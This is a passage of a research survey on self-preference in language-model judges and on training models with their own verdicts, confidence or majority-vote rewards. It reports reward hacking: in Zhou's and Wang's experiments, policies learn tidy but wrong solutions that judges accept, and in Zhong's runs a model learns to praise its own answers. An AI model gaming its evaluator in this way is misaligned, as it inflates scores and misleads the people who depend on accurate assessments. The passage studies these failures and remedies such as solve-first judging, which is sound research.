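Chae and colleagues treat this result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But every selection came from the same pool of sentences, so the wording, which strongly affects perplexity, differed much less than it does between ordinary answers. The experiment is better evidence that similar preferences about content are not enough to produce self-preference.

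### Recognition of its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. Self-recognition here means only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has any concept of itself. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and answered separately which it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

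To support the claim that recognition causes preference, the researchers changed how well models recognised their own summaries and measured how much they preferred them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models did so more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, those that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, even on news articles from a source not used in training.

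Panickssery and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Fine-tuning might have improved the models' summaries, which would justify preferring them, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning might also have increased self-preference, so the researchers trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or vowel counts. These versions followed the same trend line.

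Training on vowel counts may move recognition and preference together because a common cause affects both. One possible cause is the model's confidence in choosing between any two options, since the study measured both traits as confidence scores and fine-tuning made the models' choices more confident. The recognition training also rewarded the models for choosing their own summary from a pair, and they may have carried this habit over to the question about quality. The unrelated tasks cannot rule this out because none of them rewarded that habit.

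The evidence from individual pairs is mixed too. On one of the two news collections, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove causation. They thought proof would require tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist.

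Later evidence from code fits their account better. Pombal and colleagues tested whether nine open judges recognised each of their own outputs. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09).

These figures are correlations. A judge might both claim a program as its own and accept it as correct because the program resembles what it would write. Models also differ in how readily they claim text. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 rarely claimed any summary when shown one at a time, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim them. The recognised and unrecognised programs may therefore have been judged by different mixes of models.

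Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the judge who had made a selection, sometimes falsely. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, one of its own and one from another model. They then presented each selection separately, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
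|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling an output as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges showed this effect. A repeat with research proposals found a smaller effect of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so it did not simply make the judges more generous.

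A belief about authorship can therefore cause bias, at least when the prompt supplies it. This doesn't show that judges form such beliefs on their own when they read unlabelled text. Bias can also occur without labels. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, naming the writers reduced the bias by about 8%. Revealing a model's name also differs from saying "your own", because the name has a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour its own output and Gemini seemed to underrate its own.

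### Shared style and training data

Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much as they favoured their own. A judge's ability to recognise its own work would not explain this unless it mistook the related models' answers for its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers and found that, after allowing for quality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Models in one family usually have similar training data and often write alike, so judges may be favouring these shared features.

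In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in every pair, in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel that supplied the reference verdicts. The judges' DBG scores, which measure self-preference against that panel, fell in the cases they describe:

| Judge | Style after rewriting | Before (points) | After (points) |
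|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Only the first change is large compared with the three-point disagreement between the panel and human annotators. Even a judge that gave itself half the wins at random could have produced that fall, if rewriting had brought the two models' answers closer in quality and so raised Llama-3.1-8B's deserved win rate from about 31% to 43%. Rewriting also changes perplexity, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for style from a preference for predictable text.

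The same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k, to see whether sharing training data would reduce the bias. The resulting Llama model had a DBG score of 2.1 points, and the Qwen model scored 1.1. The versions released by the models' developers, which had different training, scored 6.1 and 7.6.

This result could arise because shared training data makes the bias harder to see. If two models learn to write in the same way, a judge's preference for that way of writing won't favour either one. The preference would show when the judge compared either of them with a model trained on different data.

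Developers often train a "student" model on text that a stronger model wrote, then use a strong model to judge the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges favoured students trained on data from a related model. The judge could be the same model that wrote the data, a model with an inheritance relationship to it, or another member of its family. They also found this bias harder to detect than those identified in earlier research. Removing the judge's own answers from a comparison would not remove it. Since the student is a separate model, the finding suggests that a judge can favour habits passed on through its text, even in answers it did not write.

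*Beyond the Surface* also looked for a cause inside the judge. Attention is how a language model weights earlier parts of a text as it processes the next token. Chen and colleagues compared the original Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version, and found that each gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them. This may partly explain the bias, but both versions also gave more attention to the tuned version's answers, which were generally better. Attention could reflect quality, and the researchers did not test whether changing it would change the verdict.

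### Repeating the same mistake

Correlated errors can also make a judge favour its own answers, even if it isn't influenced by who wrote an answer or how it is written. Suppose the judge checks an answer by solving the problem again and accepts the answer if the results match. If it repeats its own mistakes 80% of the time, and another model's wrong answers match its new result only 30% of the time, it will accept 80% of its own wrong answers but only 30% of the other model's.

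Models acting as judges also tended to favour other models whose errors resembled their own, according to research reported by The Decoder. The research introduced a measure of this similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement).

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* provides the strongest evidence that error matters, finding that it accounts for most of the measured self-preference. That finding combines cases where a judge solves the problem wrongly again and confidently accepts the matching answer with cases where it is unsure and chooses almost at random. The paper's preliminary analysis of the judges' votes suggests that they were unsure. This matters for training because random errors partly cancel over many verdicts, while a repeated mistake pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

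The remaining bias persisted when both models gave the same wrong answer, so shared error is unlikely to explain all of it. In those cases the judge must be responding to something else, such as the wording or the reasoning that led to the answer.

GPT-5's large bias on code is harder to interpret. Pombal and colleagues compared it with three other models, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. As a judge, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. Differences in test difficulty are therefore an unlikely explanation, but shared error is still possible because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its program, it could misread it the same way when judging, yet still notice an unrelated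 bug in another model's code.

### Judges trained to have different characters

Developers now train models to have a particular character, meaning a set of values and dispositions. A judge built from the same base model as the author might share that character and its blind spots. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models with different trained characters score the same stories.

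A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own model family.

This result counts against any theory that similarity between judge and author is enough to produce a strong bias. It is weaker evidence about shared error, because a story has no correct answer for both models to get wrong. It also separates a judge's standards from its self-preference. A judge can apply unusual standards to all stories, and a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to satisfy those standards even if the judge never favoured its own work.

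### What each explanation predicts for self-training

In a self-training loop, the model that writes the answers and the model that judges them share weights. All the answers being compared are the model's own, so a bonus that raises every score equally cancels out. An explanation of self-preference therefore matters here only if it predicts that the judge will favour some of the model's answers over others.

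Familiarity makes the most precise prediction. When judge and policy are the same model, text that the judge finds predictable is text that the policy was already likely to write. Suppose the reward for an answer is c times the logarithm of its probability, and that the answers are equally long. The solution to the penalised training problem then becomes:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + c/β)

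If c equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% would move to 69% and 31%. After a second round, with the updated model as both judge and reference, it would reach 84% and 16%. This happens whether or not the more common answer is right, so a written verdict would act partly like the confidence reward. Wataoka and colleagues partly support the premise, but their pairs came from different models, so they did not test whether a judge prefers the more predictable of two answers it wrote itself.

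If the judge recognised all of its own answers equally well, self-recognition would not lead it to favour one over another. The LiveCodeBench results suggest that it recognises some better than others, and is more lenient towards the ones it recognises. Training would then favour answers that the model can more easily identify as its own, and the bias could grow as those answers became more common. Panickssery and colleagues showed that preference changes along with recognition, but they trained recognition directly and did not use the judges' verdicts as a reward. If the prompt explicitly labels every candidate as the judge's own, the label cannot explain why one beats another, but it could still make the judge too quick to accept an answer or declare a task finished.

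If shared style is the cause, the policy should drift towards the phrasing and format it already uses most. Preference leakage is the closest thing to a test, since training a student on a model's text makes that model favour the student. In a self-training loop the student also becomes the next judge, which could strengthen the effect. Testing this would require tracking both the style of the answers and the judge's preferences over several rounds.

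If the judge and the policy share errors, the judge should most often accept the mistakes that the policy makes most consistently. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. If the judge makes the same mistake and accepts only the wrong answers, GRPO gives each wrong answer a weight of about +0.8 and each right one about −1.3. The update then makes the policy less likely to give the right answer.

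Researchers have tested the first part of this prediction, that judges accept their own mistakes, on fixed sets of answers. Testing the rest would require sampling many answers to each question and checking whether the judge accepts common mistakes more often than rare ones. Replacing the judge with an equally accurate model from another family would help show how much of the problem comes from the judge sharing weights with the model it judges, although the two families may make some of the same errors.

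## Training on the model's own written verdicts

In January 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University trained a language model on grades it had given its own answers, and its score on a public leaderboard doubled. In July 2026, Zhou trained smaller models on their own verdicts about their answers to mathematics problems. The models approved more and more of their answers but got no more of them right. The two training methods are similar and differ mainly in how the researchers checked the results.

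### How a model made its own training pairs

The 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models* began with Llama 2 70B, a model that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people. They used 3,200 instructions with top-ranked answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, a model trained only on the instruction examples wrote a justification and a score out of five for each answer. The researchers kept its evaluations only when the scores put the answers in the same order as people had.

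Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new instructions after reading eight examples.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model graded each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times and averaged the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair, unless they tied, and DPO trained the model on the pairs.

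If the four averages were 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7, the pair would be the first and last answers. The first round of self-training used 3,964 pairs. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the second round, which used 6,942 pairs. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the training on human data, so only two used the model's own grades.

Training on highly graded answers alone, without rejected ones, did not help. The wording of the grading prompt also mattered. Before the model had been given any grading examples, its grades matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the five-criteria prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described each grade as a category.

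### A gain that GPT-4 measured

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues also ran several tests that have answer keys:

| | Human data only | One round of self-training | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
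| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Average answer length (first model = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The final model's win rate passed those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.8%). The win rate had doubled, but scores on tests with an answer key fell slightly or stayed flat. Yuan and colleagues had expected this because their training instructions had little to do with the skills in those tests, so the falls don't prove that the gain was false. But with no rise in those scores, the evidence for the gain comes from judges' opinions of the answers.

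Longer answers may explain part of the gain, since the answers more than doubled in length and judges tend to rate longer ones higher. The researchers acknowledged this. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but the sample was small and the researchers had a stake in the result.

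The method's more ambitious goal was to improve the judge along with the policy. Human-checked grading examples first raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of training then raised it to 81.7%. The test used answers written by people, so it could not show whether the model had become more lenient towards its own mistakes.

The training also used information from outside the model. The model learned to grade from human rankings, Llama 2-Chat wrote the instructions, and Claude 2's comparisons of successive versions were used to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the method could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing better at the task.

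Later methods have improved on these scores. In *SERL* (2025), a model compares its own answers in pairs and also earns a reward for consistent judgements. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Adjusting for length deals with one objection, but a language model still decides which answer wins. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly on mathematics, where answers can be checked against an answer key.

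### A check against known answers

Zhou applied a similar loop to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In the main experiments, Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer without step-by-step reasoning so that it would give many wrong answers that the judge might accept.

In each round, the model answered 128 training questions four times each. The same model then read each question, answer and short explanation, and gave a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as acceptance. Each preference pair contained an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question, and DPO trained the model to prefer the accepted one. None of these steps used known solutions.

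Zhou then checked the final answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the known solutions. Across three training runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The gap between the two grew from 51 to 74 percentage points. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy on a smaller set of questions showed no clear change.

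The judge could have become more lenient, or the wrong answers could have become more convincing. To tell these apart, Zhou froze the original judge and had it read wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 93%. The policy had learned to write errors that even the original judge would accept. These were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before training.

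A control experiment replaced the judge's verdict with the exact-match check and kept the data and algorithm the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. Under the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points with no gain in accuracy. The inflation therefore came from the reward, not from DPO itself. Even with a perfect reward, the model learned little in such a short run, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weaker evidence than the rising pass rate.

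### Why low accuracy leaves room for a large gap

The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, or 1 minus the true-positive rate. Subtracting accuracy from the formula for the pass rate then gives:

judge-truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers, which is 190, and 65% of the 800 wrong ones, which is 520. The pass rate is therefore 71%, 51 points above the true accuracy of 20%. If training raises the false-positive rate to 90%, the judge accepts 720 wrong answers. The pass rate rises to 91% and the gap to 71 points, although the model still gets only 200 questions right.

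The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, and rejecting right answers only narrows the gap, so:

judge-truth gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between it and accuracy can reach 80 points when accuracy is 20%, but only 16 points when accuracy is 84%.

The high-accuracy settings in Zhou's study fit this pattern. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it got 84% of a related set of mathematics problems right, and the gap after self-training was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the gap was −4.1 points, because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

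Even in the mathematics setting, where accuracy was 84%, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. The small gap therefore offers little reassurance about training, because a model has the most to learn from the questions it gets wrong.

Zhou treats one minus the accuracy before training as the practical ceiling on the gap, reasoning that self-training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. The gap can exceed that ceiling if accuracy falls. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO against separate judges whose weights stayed fixed. One half-billion-parameter policy began at 33% accuracy, which put its ceiling at 67 points. After 150 steps, its judge, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accepted practically every answer, but only 2% were right, a gap of 98 points.

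### Wrong answers that other judges accept

If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught the new errors. Zhou tested this by showing Qwen3-4B's answers to several others, which had played no part in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each one accepted in one training run:

| Judge | Before self-training | After self-training |
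|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet it accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over three runs. It also rejected 36% of the right answers after training, up from 25% before.

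Three judges help most when they make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed about 47% of the wrong answers, but the judges tended to accept the same ones. Zhou attributes this to every judge responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that each of three judges accepts half of all moderately plausible wrong answers. If they decide independently, all three accept about 13% of them. If training makes the wrong answers more plausible, so that each judge accepts 90%, all three accept 73%. A stricter voting rule lowers these figures, but they still rise as wrong answers become more plausible.

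Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. To satisfy all three judges, the policy had to produce wrong answers that convinced judges in general.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them. For a single program, the judge-truth gap was 20 points. When the model chose the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An agent that submits the attempt it rates highest could therefore rate its work much higher without succeeding much more often.

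The failure does not always occur. When Gemma 3 12B trained on its own verdicts, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed flat in all five. The choice of judge also matters for agents that operate computers. In *SeekJudge* (2026), 75 steps of training against one judge, CUAJudge, raised the pass rate under that judge by 30.1 points but the pass rate under a rule-based check by only 5.1 points. The gap was much smaller with the paper's own judge.

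### How much of the failure is self-preference

Self-preference is an obvious suspect when a model approves so many of its own mistakes. Zhou did not set out to measure it, but the runs with Gemma make a rough comparison possible. Before self-training, the two models accepted these shares of each other's wrong answers and their own:

| Judge | Qwen3-4B's wrong answers | Gemma 3 12B's wrong answers |
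|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 54% |

In the first row, Qwen accepted its own mistakes 31 points more often than Gemma's. Most of this gap seems to come from Qwen's mistakes being more convincing, rather than from self-preference, because Gemma also accepted Qwen's mistakes more often than its own, by 22 points. If neither model favoured itself, the two gaps should be equal. They differ by about 8 points, which would correspond to an average self-preference of about 4 points per judge. This estimate is crude, since it covers only two models and the two sets of answers came from different numbers of questions.

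Training also made the wrong answers more convincing to the judge that supplied the reward. Qwen3-4B's acceptance of its own wrong answers rose by 26 points, while Gemma's acceptance of them rose by 15 and Llama's by 9. Gemma's rise was smaller partly because its acceptance rate started high. With Gemma as the policy, however, the outside judge was affected just as much. Gemma's acceptance of its own wrong answers rose by 21 to 28 points across the three runs where the inflation occurred, and Qwen3-4B's acceptance of them rose by 27 and 29 points in two of those runs.

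Wang provides a more direct test because the judges were always separate from the model being trained. Each judge read a problem and a solution and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations of judge and policy for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy rose by at most 4 points in any combination, and it fell sharply under several weaker judges. When the reward came from the answer key, the larger policy gained about 5 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain under either kind of reward.

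In one example of what the policies learned to exploit, a Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a solution with an addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

Better judges stayed reliable for longer. The next table shows the results for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The second column gives the probability that, before training, the judge scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

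| Judge | Ability to tell right from wrong | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

The results show no consistent effect of the judge's model family, though they cannot rule out a small one. The largest Qwen judge did best, even though the policy is also a Qwen model. If a preference for familiar text had driven the failure, the Qwen judges should have done worst. Among the three judges that began with similar ability, the Llama judge accepted fewer wrong answers late in training than the Qwen judge, and the OLMo judge accepted more.

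The main cause is therefore that judges in general tend to accept answers that look right. Self-preference may add a few points, and training against any one judge adds some errors which that judge tends to miss. Replacing the self-judge with a model from another family can help if the new judge is stricter or more able, but the new judge still shares the main weakness. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the gap after training was 40 points, compared with about 61 for the self-judge on the same questions. Part of that difference existed before training, because Llama already accepted fewer of Qwen's errors.

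The problem can be hard to see in training logs because accuracy can rise anyway. In 11 of Wang's 12 combinations, the policy's sampled answers became more accurate during training. In the four combinations that Wang examined more closely, most of this rise came from sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. After 50 steps against the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers were 23 points more accurate, but its accuracy when always choosing the most probable next token changed by 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The model had become more consistent without clearly becoming better at mathematics. Early training with the answer key as reward also produced sharpening, so sharpening alone is not a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge.

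### Making the judge answer first

Stricter instructions did little to stop the judge from accepting wrong answers. Zhou's stricter prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, but after self-training, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which it could still see. The verdict was "accept" only if the two matched. The same model now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and a Llama judge accepted 3.5%. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

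The improvement follows from how the rule works. If the judge solves the problem independently, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake. That cannot happen more often than the judge gets those problems wrong:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked on them properly, so the limit was 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers often differ. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above the limit, so the judge with the stricter prompt cannot have been solving the problems independently. Zhou calls this influence of the visible answer "anchoring" and calculates a minimum for it:

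information passing from the candidate to the judge's own answer ≥ 2 × (0.719 − 0.07)² = 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits

The calculation assumes that the judge followed its instruction to solve each problem and then compare the results. A judge that ignored the instruction and approved most answers would also exceed the 7% limit.

Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason at more length before it scores. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its format put the score before the explanation. In the runs with Gemma, the model that solved the problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained against judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking, while those trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b.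 Because that model is itself a judge, the improvement could reflect better answers or answers that get high scores from judges in general.

Using the solve-first verdict as the training reward prevented the inflation. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the model's accuracy on the problems did not noticeably improve.

The remedy depends on the judge's ability to solve the task. When an 8-billion-parameter judge first wrote its own solutions to the programming problems, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

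This limit matters more in practice than the main experiment suggests. In that experiment, the policy had to answer without reasoning and got 21% right, while the same model as judge could get 93% right. The judge was much more accurate only because the policy wasn't allowed to reason. A developer training a model at the edge of its ability would let it reason in both roles, and the judge would then be about as likely to fail as the policy.

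Suppose such a model gets a certain problem right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 60% of the time. If it judges answers by first solving the problem itself, it would accept that mistake 60% of the time and the right answer only 30% of the time, so training would favour the mistake. The reward would measure agreement between the model's attempts, which can reinforce a common error whether or not the judge sees the candidate answer.

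Solving first also requires two answers that a program can compare. Zhou leaves open-ended work for later research and suggests that judges could commit to criteria or to tests that a program can run. Judges that use tools to run checks could extend the same principle to tasks they can't solve unaided.

### Self-grading with no right answer

Some training questions have no correct answer. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. The prompts covered its feelings, its welfare, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and GRPO trained it on that reward.

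Zhong ran this 60 times, for 600 steps each. In half of the runs, the follow-up question asked only what reward the model would give its answer. In the other half, it also told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The reward for the rating itself depended only on whether the number was valid, so the model got no direct reward for giving a high one. But training made any answer that tended to precede a high rating more likely.

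All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models differed. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained versions claimed identities ranging from Llama 3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one expressed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Within a run, the answers to different questions were largely consistent.

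GRPO's handling of rewards may help explain the divergence. Each prompt had a group of 16 answers. Suppose 15 receive a 9 and one receives an 8. Under standard GRPO, the lone answer gets a weight of about −3.9 and each of the others about +0.26. The weights would be the same if the lone answer had received a 0. An arbitrary difference of one point can therefore change the policy as much as a serious difference in quality. The updated model also rates the next answers, so an early accident could change both the answers and the standard for judging them. Garg's finding that a judge's trained character alters its scores for identical stories makes this more plausible.

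One version learned to praise itself, writing "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." Policies can learn to do this with other judges too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions, warns that a policy can raise its score by inserting praise into its predictions without making them more accurate. The project counters this by basing part of the reward on rules that the judge cannot influence.

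After training, many of Zhong's models claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering. The untrained model had always denied all three. These claims are weak evidence about the models' inner states, partly because many of the models had started answering "yes" to almost any question.

Zhong describes the work as a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Random rewards might also have made the runs diverge, in which case the model's judgement would explain less of the divergence. The experiment used a very small model, and larger ones may judge more consistently. Zhong could show that the 60 models had diverged but could not rank them without correct answers to compare against. With mathematics problems, an answer key could have identified the runs that had gone wrong.

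## Training on agreement and confidence

Rewards based on agreement or confidence don't use a judge, so a wrong solution gets no extra reward for being well presented. But they favour the answers the model already tends to give, and training can strengthen that tendency until accuracy collapses.

### Two rewards computed from the model's own samples

A program calculates the majority-vote reward from several answers to the same question:

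majority-vote reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

If eight attempts at a problem give the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once, each attempt that answered 12 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, even if 12 is wrong.

The confidence reward that averages log probabilities is:

confidence reward = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is one token's probability. This reward is the negative logarithm of perplexity. For the two short answers in the earlier example, with perplexities of 2.8 and 5.6, the rewards would be about −1.0 and −1.7.

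### Why the most common answer takes over

He and colleagues derived the effect of majority voting from the known solution to the penalised training problem, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer. Its reward is 1 and every other answer's is 0, so a full update gives:

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

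The other answers together had probability 1 − p, and after the update they have (1 − p) divided by the same bracket. Taking the ratio of the two removes the bracket:

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds, where odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, whether or not that answer is correct. The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor.

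Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.35, and various other answers the rest of the time. If the odds of the majority answer double at each step, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
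| Other answers | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The lead grows from five percentage points to 75. If the correct answer had started at 0.40, it would have reached 0.84 in the same way. This effect, called sharpening, helps only if the correct answer was ahead at the start.

Actual training takes a small step after each batch and covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues proved that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four mathematics problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per step. Each majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, never lost its lead, and had more than 98% after 50 steps.

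A stable majority is a weaker assumption with eight samples, the number He and colleagues used in most of their training. At probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the correct answer would often win a vote among eight samples, so chance in the first few steps could decide which answer becomes dominant.

### Early gains and later collapse

When the majority answer is correct, majority voting gives the same rewards as an answer key. A model that is usually right should therefore learn about the same from either, at least at first. He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with each reward, and evaluating it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the majority-vote model matched and sometimes beat the one trained with the answer key. Later, the majority-vote model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

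The researchers tested whether better settings would prevent the decline. For five rewards based on agreement or confidence, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the strength of the penalty and the number of samples. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

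The rewards failed in different ways:

- The product of all the token probabilities led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1.
- Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. The confidence reward defined above failed in this way.
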